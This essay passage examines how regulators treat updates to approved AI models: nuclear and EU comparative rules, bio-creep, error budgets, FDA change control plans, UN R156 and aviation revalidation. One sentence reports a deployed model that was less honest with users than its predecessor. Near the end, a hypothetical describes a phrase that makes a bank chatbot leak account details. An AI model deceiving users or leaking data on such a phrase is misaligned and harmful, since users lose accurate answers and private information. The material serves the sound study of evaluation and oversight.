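A developer that followed the nuclear rule would change one thing at a time. It would first run the new test on the approved version, which lowers the score from 6% to 3%. Because this moves the score further from the limit, somebody independent would have to approve the test before the developer could rely on it. If the approved version had scored 8%, the developer could have adopted the test without approval. In both cases, it would then compare the two model versions on the same test.

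The other parts of the rule also apply. To decide whether two tests give essentially the same result, the developer can run the approved version several times on the old test and see how much the score varies. If it ranges from 5.7% to 6.3%, a new marking program that gives 5.9% has made no clear difference. If the approver accepted the test because skilled attackers spent 40 hours on it, those 40 hours are part of the method, and the developer needs approval to cut them to ten, even if the prompts and marking stay the same.

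Sometimes the old test is no longer useful, because the new model has seen the questions in training or gets nearly all of them right. The developer then has to run both versions on a new test, which is possible only if the approved version has been kept in working order. A company that rents its model from a supplier may find that the supplier has already withdrawn the approved version.

### Reference models in the EU's code

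The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also has a comparative rule, which reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

Developers normally have to arrange for independent outsiders to evaluate a model, but a similarly safe model can be exempt, as the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The developer of such a model may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

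A model can serve as the reference if its risks were judged acceptable in the code's full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its design, abilities and safeguards. It can assume this for its own models but may have difficulty meeting this condition for a competitor's. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

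The developer then has to show, for the risk in question, that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The benchmark condition concerns ability, so a lower score is better here. It suits a smaller, cheaper version of an approved model, or a lightly fine-tuned one. A major upgrade will usually fail it, because developers intend upgrades to be more capable. The condition is also a poor check on conduct. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor, and a quick test of its skill in biology or hacking would not have revealed that.

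If read strictly, the requirements for a reference model prevent a developer from using the exemption for model B because it resembles A, then for C because it resembles B, and so on, until the latest model is quite different from the last one anybody assessed in full.

### How small losses add up

Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. A company tests a new drug against the current one and shows that it is not much worse. The next company tests its own drug against the new one, and after several rounds the latest drug may be much worse than the original, although each drug passed its trial. The hospital's classifier could decline in the same way. If it lost 1.5 points with each update, within the permitted 2, ten updates would take it from 90% to 75%.

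The nuclear rule leaves some room for this. It compares each change with the safety analysis report as updated, including changes the owner has made under the rule since the last update, so each change starts from the results of earlier ones. If reviewers treated a 2% increase in the frequency of an accident as minimal, 35 such changes could double it. The fixed limits in criterion 7 restrict how far the barriers can decline, and 10 CFR 50.46 adds up small changes to the emergency cooling calculation. The 80% floor similarly limits the classifier's decline, but it would still allow a loss of ten points.

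Software makes the problem worse because a manufacturer can change it quickly and cheaply. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in medical software that a manufacturer may update automatically under an agreed policy. They also considered bad motives for making changes. Companies have used pointless product changes to extend patents, sell an old product as new, and make it harder for competitors to show that their own products are as good.

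Their definition of an acceptable change therefore requires some improvement. A new version must be no more than a set margin worse on every measure, and better on at least one. If *m*<sub>k</sub> is the score on measure *k*, and *ε*<sub>k</sub> is the margin for it, the conditions are:

*m*<sub>k</sub>(new) ≥ *m*<sub>k</sub>(old) − *ε*<sub>k</sub> for every measure

*m*<sub>k</sub>(new) > *m*<sub>k</sub>(old) for at least one measure

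For a program that gives yes-or-no answers, the usual measures are sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in the evaluation for its American approval. With a margin of 5 points, a new version with 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity would be acceptable, but one with 81% and 95% would not, because its sensitivity is 6 points lower than the approved version's.

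A regulator can add measures for particular groups of patients, so that a gain for most people cannot hide a serious loss for a few. But each added measure makes approval harder, even for a good version. A version with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

Even with the requirement for improvement, a series of acceptable changes can make a device worse. Suppose ContaCT's maker proposes a version that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, then another that loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 points of sensitivity. After both changes, the device is 1.25 points worse on each measure.

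| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% |
| First update | 84.5% | 90.25% |
| Second update | 85.75% | 87.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the second update is worse than the original on both measures. After 20 such updates, sensitivity would be 74.5% and specificity 76.5%. Better testing would not prevent this, because each new version does meet the definition when the approver compares it with the last, and a larger test would only show that more clearly.

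### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern for a series of updates, using a margin of 0.05 on both measures. At each of 200 time points, the developer proposed a version 0.025 worse than the current one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, switching which measure got worse each time. If the approver accepts every proposal, each measure falls by 0.0125 every two steps. The number of new patients available for testing started at 200 and rose by ten each time.

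They ran the simulation 50 times for each policy. The table gives the averages, and the number of versions includes the original.

| What the approver compares each proposal with | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it keeps the original | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| The original version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| The latest approved version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
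| Every earlier approved version, with an error budget | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 1.9 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

Comparing each update with the latest version let both measures fall by about 0.07 in total, more than the margin allowed for any single update. The other policies allowed about one change and then prevented further decline.

If new versions are compared only with the original, a developer can lose everything it has gained since then without breaking the rule. This method is simple and looks good enough on the results above, and a manufacturer could argue that a product which was good enough to approve should remain the standard. But it did less well in another simulation by Feng and colleagues, in which the proposals improved for the first 15 steps, then got worse and better in alternating runs of ten. The original version scored about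 0.70 on both measures. When proposals were compared with the original, about 43 were approved, many of them worse than versions already in use, and the final scores were about 0.75. When they were compared with every earlier approved version, about three were approved and the scores reached 0.80.

Comparing each new version with the latest approved one did slightly better still in this simulation. This method fails when each loss is small enough to pass on its own, because the losses can add up over several changes. Comparing with the original version doesn't protect improvements made since then. Checking against every approved version guards against both problems.

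### An error budget

Another problem with repeated testing is that bad versions sometimes pass by luck. If each bad version independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 will pass.

Feng and colleagues limit this by keeping the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 within a moving window that reaches back 15 time points. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Each proposal is allowed some chance of passing wrongly, and these chances can add up to no more than 0.2 across the window. When a proposal's test drops out of the window, the developer can use its share for new proposals. With 16 proposals in the window and an even split, each would be allowed a chance of 0.2 ÷ 16, or 1.25%.

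The policy does not have to divide this 1.25% further among all the earlier versions. It compares the proposal with the oldest approved version, then with the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A proposal can be wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 1.25%, however many comparisons follow.

The more generous policy returns budget for bad approvals to a developer that proves real progress, on the reasoning that an occasional drop matters less if the product keeps improving. A version becomes a new "benchmark" if tests show that it is better than the last benchmark on some measure and no worse on any, and each new benchmark adds to the budget. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are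 each acceptable compared with the other.

Such strictness slows down good updates. In a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, all the approval policies ended at about 0.80, but at different speeds. Averaged over the whole period, the version in use scored 0.790 if the approver accepted everything, 0.770 with comparison against the latest version, and 0.753 with the error budget. In the meantime, patients would have had a less accurate product than necessary. When the developer instead retrained on growing data, the version in use similarly averaged about 2 points lower with the error budget than with comparison against the latest version. The two policies still finished within half a point of each other, because a developer that keeps improving its model eventually proposes a gain large enough to prove.

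### Changing patients and reused tests

These guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. If they change in a way that affects all versions alike, the comparisons may still hold. In the hardest simulation, every proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times, as a program for lung disease might be better only in winter. The error budget did not prevent bad approvals. The version in use averaged 0.687 on both measures, compared with about 0.71 if the approver had kept the original. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their policies.

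The developer also needs to learn the right answers for new patients. For a blood test that the company GRAIL was designing to detect cancer early, the right answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. Evaluating an update could therefore take years, and the test result may affect which patients doctors examine further.

Another assumption is that the developer tests each version on data collected after proposing it. Many AI developers reuse the same test, and can end up choosing versions that just happen to do well on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a classifier that all have a true rate of 90%, and tests them on the same 400 tumours. If their errors are unrelated, the best variant will score about 93%. Comparing it with the approved version on those tumours would then show an improvement that does not exist.

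Researchers had already worked on this problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same hidden data. Feng and colleagues point out that those methods do not work for an update that uses a new measurement, such as an extra blood marker, because the old test data does not contain it. In 2022 Feng and other statisticians published methods for approving updates to medical models on a reused test set. The developer receives only coarse results, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. The error allowance from each approved change passes to later ones.

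If an error budget covers a product's whole life, the developer never gets any of it back, and approvals become rarer and rarer. If it covers only a short window, bad approvals can build up over the years. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

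## The view that the procedure for changes should be approved in advance

A developer needs a regulator's permission before using an automatic update policy. Supporters of advance approval want the regulator to give that permission once, when it approves the product. The regulator would agree to certain kinds of change, the tests for each and the scores a new version must reach. A new version that stays within those kinds of change and passes the tests could then go into use without another application.

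### What waiting costs

In the US, significant changes to a medical device generally need a further submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorized in 2024. Most went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and their median time from submission to clearance was 151 days. The figure covers both new and updated products, so a simple update may take less time.

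Suppose a retrained tumour classifier finds 92% of tumours instead of 90%, and hospitals use it on 20,000 patients with tumours a year. During a 151-day FDA review, the old version would miss about 165 more tumours than the new one. A developer who retrains every three months would also finish the next version before the FDA cleared this one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of the same bottleneck for AI in the operating theatre.

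Reviews also stop bad versions, which may justify the delay. Suppose some retrained versions find 10 points fewer tumours than the old one, and the rest bring the 2-point gain. Assume also, in favour of review, that a reviewer always spots the bad versions and that tests agreed in advance never do. If hospitals notice the loss after two months, each bad version leads to about 333 extra missed tumours, and reviewing every update does more good than harm only if at least a third of new versions are bad. If nobody notices for two years, each bad version leads to 4,000 extra missed tumours, and review is worthwhile even if only one version in 25 is bad. The case for advance approval depends heavily on how soon somebody would notice a bad update.

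Advance approval has another attraction. A developer who fixes the tests and pass marks before training cannot choose them to suit the results.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices, giving a legal basis for exempting changes made under such a plan from new submissions. The section covers every type of device, and using a plan is optional, as officials explain in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

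The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device.

### What a plan contains

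A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and release each one.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These may include retraining for better accuracy, a new source of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), or better performance in a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for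 them.

The protocol has to cover data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer explains, for example, how it will keep test cases away from the people who train the model, what will trigger retraining, how it will tell users about an update and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which protects against bio-creep.

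The manufacturer also has to commit to recording a failed test and withholding the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Some such exception is necessary because a corrupted file can ruin a good test. But the manufacturer carries out the investigation, and a manufacturer that keeps finding excuses gets extra chances to pass by luck.

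Under a separate rule, a competitor that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan must use the version of that device from before any of the plan's changes. Otherwise, the competitor could base its comparison on a version the FDA had never reviewed.

### From authorisation to a refused update

When a new version is ready, the manufacturer first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether it has followed the protocol and met the pass marks. If so, it documents the change and releases the new version. If not, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical products.

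| Proposed update | In the plan? | Protocol followed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software runs on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Yes | Yes | No submission |
| Ventilator software, retrained for patients with a particular disorder, but checked against a different standard of truth | Yes | No | New submission |
| Skin-lesion software gives its analysis directly to patients | No | – | New submission |

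The intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA gives no numbers for it, but suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the non-inferiority margin is 2 percentage points. The lower confidence bound on any new version's detection rate must then be at least 93%.

The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on recordings of 2,000 emergencies. The new version detects 1,890 of them, or 94.5%, with a lower bound of about 93.7%. On the same recordings, false alarms drop from 4,000 to 3,000. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without asking the FDA, although the best estimate is that it detects slightly fewer emergencies than the previous version.

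A second retrained version raises even fewer false alarms and detects 1,875 emergencies, or 93.75%, with a lower bound of about 92.8%. That bound would be close enough if the comparison were with the first update, but it is too far below the original device's result, so the manufacturer cannot release this version under the plan.

In the FDA's example of an update outside the plan, a manufacturer retrains a model to raise its sensitivity. The sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, but staff notice that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission to the FDA.

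The refusal is reasonable, even though the new version is apparently more useful than the old one, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. If the monitor warns of a crisis that arrives 12 hours later, somebody has to decide whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. A manufacturer that set the time limit for a correct warning after seeing the results could make almost any predictor look good.

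Some manufacturers have used their plans on real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity endpoints that the developers had set for the original device. They also checked that it did not perform materially worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

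### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that some barriers to using plans are still unidentified.

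Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of 28 devices from 2024, 15 of them in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology devices with plans. Of these, 22 were cleared in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than Almarie and colleagues found for 2024 alone. The public records are part of the problem, because the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices were inconsistent for 9 of the 34. In all three counts, only a small minority of devices have plans, but the radiology figures suggest that the number is growing.

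Outsiders learn little about what the plans contain. Dabek's team looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, a scheme for notifying users and an impact assessment, and found all four in 72% of cases. The radiology review gave public documentation an average score of 5 out of 8. None of the public summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a threshold at which a decline would trigger retraining. The FDA may have seen such details in the confidential plans, but a hospital choosing a device cannot check whether they are there.

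That gap matters because advance approval works best when people notice bad updates quickly, and existing reporting systems may not help them do so. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance because such a decline is not a reportable event.

The radiology review reports that the FDA recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on scans, from 510(k) review. The radiology review interprets the refusal as a sign that the agency still prefers plans to lighter regulation for handling later changes.

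### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that if a system continues to learn after sale, changes are not substantial when the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that retrains its model by hand can rely instead on the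 definition, which excludes planned changes.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider has to give for a change to count as predetermined. "We will retrain the model every quarter on new applications" might be enough, or the provider might also need to state the data, the tests and the pass marks. The FDA's guidance is much more specific.

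For many high-risk systems, no outsider approves the planned changes. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore decide which future changes to plan for, and later decide that an update is one of them. Market authorities can investigate, but advance approval in the FDA's sense requires agreement from someone other than the developer.

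These rules do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the requirements by leaving the design alone, but may have to meet them all if it replaces the tool's outdated model in 2028. The rule is meant to bring changed systems under control, but it could encourage companies to keep some old models in use for longer.

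Medical devices in the EU also come under the Medical Device Regulation, whose test for a significant change differs from the AI Act's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices whose models never change. The proposed reform would introduce plans like the FDA's.

### Approving the carmaker's procedure

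UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates for road vehicles. It entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. An approval authority inspects the carmaker's software update management system, the procedure the company uses to prepare, check and record updates. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The regulation does not require carmakers to list their future updates.

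Before each update, the carmaker must identify which vehicles will receive it and check whether the new software is compatible with their other parts. It must also check whether the update affects anything the authority examined when it approved that type of vehicle. A change to the music player probably does not, so the carmaker can record its assessment and send out the update. If a change to the steering software affects the approved steering system, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

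The regulation also requires that the vehicle have enough power to complete the update, and that it return to the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. These requirements protect the driver when an installation fails, but not when an update installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive worse.

| Rule | What is agreed in advance | Who agrees to it | What goes back for approval |
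|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | Specific changes, tests and pass marks | The FDA | Most significant changes that are unlisted or fail |
| EU AI Act | Changes planned at the first assessment | Often only the provider | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and new purposes |
| R156 | The company's procedure for handling updates | The vehicle approval authority | Changes that affect approved systems |

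R156 therefore doesn't require anyone to predict every change, but it saves less time on the important ones. A carmaker may send out many trivial updates under its certificate and still need separate approval for a new version of its automated driving system. The NRC's proposed programme for checking reactor models goes further, because an owner with an acceptable programme could revise some safety calculations without review.

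### Changes nobody foresaw

A list of changes made at the time of approval cannot include changes that nobody has thought of yet. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this as a serious limit, since the makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. A new training method, an unfamiliar disease or a scanner that works on a different principle could each require an update that is not on the list.

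A supporter can reply that this delays some changes but does not make patients less safe, because an unlisted change goes through ordinary review, as it would if the plan did not exist. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a revised plan, and the agency intends to focus its review on the parts that have changed.

This is a good reply for a product with many routine updates and an occasional surprise. It is weaker if the most valuable updates are usually surprises, because the plan speeds up only the changes that matter least. That could explain the low number of plans, but there are simpler explanations, such as unfamiliarity with a new procedure or the work of writing a protocol.

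Manufacturers could try to avoid the limit by describing changes more broadly. However, a description such as "improve accuracy by any suitable method" would cover almost everything, and nobody could work out which tests it needed. The FDA accepts a broader set of changes if the manufacturer commits to more comprehensive testing.

### Losses the agreed tests miss

Tests written in advance can miss a new kind of failure even when the change itself is on the list. The intensive-care monitor passed by detecting 1,890 of 2,000 emergencies. Suppose 100 of those emergencies involved patients with pacemakers, and the original device detected 95 of them but the retrained one detected 70. Of the other 1,900 emergencies, the original detected 1,805 and the retrained one detected 1,820. The retrained device's total still satisfies the plan, but it misses six times as many emergencies among patients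 with pacemakers.

The FDA asks manufacturers to identify high-risk groups and test them separately, as the makers of Fibresolve did with subgroups. This would reveal the problem if the plan's writers had thought of pacemakers. But if they added every conceivable group, even good versions would keep failing.

A reviewer might overlook pacemakers too, but a reviewer in 2029 would know about failures discovered after the FDA agreed to a plan in 2025, and could ask for results in a group that had since caused concern. Under the plan, the manufacturer would only have to run the 2025 tests, and could release the update if it passed.

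Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by making plans expire, as R156 certificates do. The tests would then be at most a few years out of date, and the regulator would not have to review every update in between. Better monitoring would also help, particularly if hospitals had to report how often the device missed an emergency in each main group of patients. The manufacturer could then detect the loss among patients with pacemakers within months, even though nobody had predicted it.

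### When the base model belongs to somebody else

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into a plan. The model, its prompts, the sources a device retrieves information from and the safeguards around it may all change, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Many manufacturers also rent the model from a supplier that may update it after the device goes on sale, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes.

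Suppose the maker of an assistant that summarises patients' records for a hospital writes "replace the base model with the supplier's next version" in its plan. That change could alter every summary, so the maker would not know which tests to list. Even after Usama and Qadir's narrow fine-tuning, most of the changed decisions fell outside the declared area. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

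The maker could ask its supplier to keep one fixed version available, and could switch to another only after testing it. This would prevent unannounced changes, but the maker would still have to decide what to test, and suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

The FDA raised some of these difficulties in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. One idea is to evaluate a generative device somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, who do not have to show how they would handle every possible case. The manufacturer would test the device's knowledge and reasoning on structured benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical settings. A plan could build on this by specifying the examination in advance instead of listing the changes. The maker of the hospital assistant would then give each new base model the same examination, whatever the supplier had changed.

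The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a language model may pass a hard medical examination and still misread a date or fail to notice that two records belong to different people. Examiners don't need to test doctors for many basic mistakes like these, because any doctor who passes can be expected to avoid them. An examination that stays the same for years may also end up in training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model will do with new patients.

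The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this might include monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's product. A manufacturer that rents its model would need the supplier's cooperation to do this, because the manufacturer can observe the model's answers but not the changes to the model that affect them.

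None of this is policy yet. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the head of the FDA's digital health centre, Rick Abramson, has said the goal is formal guidance. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly also require changes to the law. Developers are going ahead in the meantime, and in 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to at least two generative products that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This status speeds up development and review but does not permit the makers to sell the products.

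## The view that a changed model is a new system

A regulator that examines every new base model in the same way, whatever the supplier has changed, already treats each one much like a new product. Some safety engineers would extend this to any retrained model. They hold that a test result applies only to the exact model tested, so there is no evidence about a retrained model until someone tests it.

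Supporters need not think the new version is worse. Adelard explains their reasoning most fully. Nearly all the confidence anyone can have in a learned model comes from testing, and a test covers only the version tested. Nobody can predict which results a change will alter, so the developer has to repeat every test. With conventional software, engineers can often show which results a change will not affect.

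### How ordinary software avoids full retesting

Aviation has a well-developed method for finding and rechecking what a software change affects. DO-178C, the main international standard for software in aircraft, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. When they modify an approved program, they follow these links to find the affected area. They also analyse how data and control pass between parts of the program and whether its timing has changed. Then they re-verify the affected area, which may be larger than the part they edited.

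Suppose a flight program has 3,000 tests, and an engineer changes the fuel level that triggers a warning. The links lead to two functions and 25 tests. Another function uses the warning, which adds 40 tests. The engineers rerun 65 tests and keep the other 2,935 results, because they can show that the change does not reach the code those tests cover.

Suppose a learned model finds runways in camera images, and its developer adds 500 pictures of snowy runways to the 100,000 in the training set. The developer cannot trace the new pictures to particular weights or tests, and the retrained model may do better in snow but worse at night. According to Adelard, even reordering the same training data can significantly affect the result.

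Adelard therefore concludes that any change to the training inputs is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. The developer must also check whatever it changed, such as the labels on the snow pictures. If the tests reveal a new kind of error, the developer may have to repeat the hazard analysis, the study of how the system could cause harm.

Changes other than retraining can also undermine the evidence. If the aircraft gets a camera with a different lens, the old test images may no longer resemble what the model receives, even though its weights are the same. Adelard advises operators to consider this burden during development, since it may be manageable only for systems that will rarely change.

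### Frozen and learning models in aviation

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), including models trained with or without labelled examples, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detailed rules for aircraft to aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

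Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal was planned for 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*.

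A technical standard is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE once gave a target date of December 2025. In August 2025, the committee opened a draft for comment, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in June 2026.

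Both efforts start from a frozen model, which the developer trains beforehand and fixes at approval. EASA based its proposal on its earlier *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers these models but not those that keep learning in flight. ED-324 also focuses on models trained before installation.

A retrained model is a change to an approved design. EASA, or a company it has authorised to approve such changes, has to accept the retrained model before the aircraft can fly with it. An airline's data can still improve the model, as long as the developer collects the data, retrains on the ground and submits the result as a new frozen version.

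Reinforcement learning is a separate matter, because a developer can train a model that way and then freeze it. EASA added reinforcement learning and more advanced automation to its guidance in June 2026. EUROCAE plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on how far ED-324 suits reinforcement learning.

Adelard would allow models that learn during operation only in uses where any future behaviour would be tolerable. A learning controller for the tank of contaminated water could qualify, because the monitor closes the valve regardless of what the controller has learned. A learning runway detector probably could not, unless something else on the aircraft could catch its mistakes.

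A model's performance can change even when its weights are frozen. Adelard warns of data drift, a change in a model's inputs, which can happen gradually as a sensor deteriorates. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, expected an AI system that detects other aircraft to have continuous safety assessment once in service.

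### The price of starting again

Full retesting takes more work for some kinds of model than for others. A developer can label 5,000 tumour scans once and test every later version of a classifier on them with little extra work. A chatbot may answer the same 5,000 questions in new words after each update, so somebody has to read the answers again. At six minutes each, that takes 500 hours per version, or 6,000 hours a year for monthly updates. Another AI model could mark the answers, but the developer would need evidence that its marking is reliable.

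Fast release schedules make complete revalidation harder. If it took two months, a developer with a new version ready within a month, as OpenAI had with GPT-6.1 Astra, would have to skip versions or combine several changes into one. Combining changes reduces testing but makes it harder to identify which one caused a new error.

Test results from earlier versions also provide some evidence about a retrained model. Suppose a developer has retrained the tumour classifier 20 times on similar data, and every version found between 89% and 91% of tumours. If the next version comes from the same process, the chance that it will score below all 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The earlier results are evidence about the training process, but they do not show which tumours the new version will miss.

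Supporters of this view can accept that a good record with earlier updates is a reason to expect the next one to pass, and still insist on the test. For a classifier, the developer can run the test with little effort. The record is also much less useful after a major upgrade, because a larger model trained on different data is not just another result of the same process.

### When the old version is the problem

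Requiring a full assessment keeps the old version in service longer, and that version may be getting worse. Suppose hospitals buy new scanners, and the approved classifier's detection rate falls from 90% to 84%. If a retrained version would restore the rate to 90% but revalidation takes six months, hospitals that together see 20,000 tumour patients a year would miss about 600 more tumours in that time.

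Supporters of the view have particular reason to worry about new scanners. If evidence applies only to one exact model under the conditions of its test, a change of scanner weakens the evidence for the old version even though nobody has changed the model. The approver therefore has to choose between two versions with incomplete evidence, and refusing the new one is not necessarily the cautious choice.

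Developers can plan for slow approval when they choose training data. According to Adelard, data that closely matches present conditions may give better accuracy, while more varied data may help the model withstand change. If each replacement needs months of testing, it may be worth giving up some accuracy for a model that lasts longer.

Security problems leave less time for revalidation. Suppose somebody discovers a phrase that makes a bank's chatbot reveal customers' account details. The bank can retrain the model in three days, but revalidating it takes six weeks, and thieves can use the phrase in the meantime.

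The bank can first cut off the model's access to account details without changing the model itself. The access controls are ordinary software, so engineers can use impact analysis and retest only the affected parts. Customers lose a service for six weeks, but the bank does not have to rush an untested model into use. This works less well if the service is essential, as with software that handles emergency calls. In that case, an approver could allow the retrained model after a shorter set of tests, on condition that the developer completes the rest by a fixed date.

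### What a complete retest can miss

"Complete" revalidation repeats every test the developer has, but those tests may have gaps. Developers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. Adelard points out that good results on the test part show that the model fits the data, but do not reveal a fault that both parts share.

Airports paint a large X on a closed runway. If none of the runway detector's images contains an X, the developer can retrain the detector ten times and pass every test each time without learning whether it would guide a pilot towards a closed runway.

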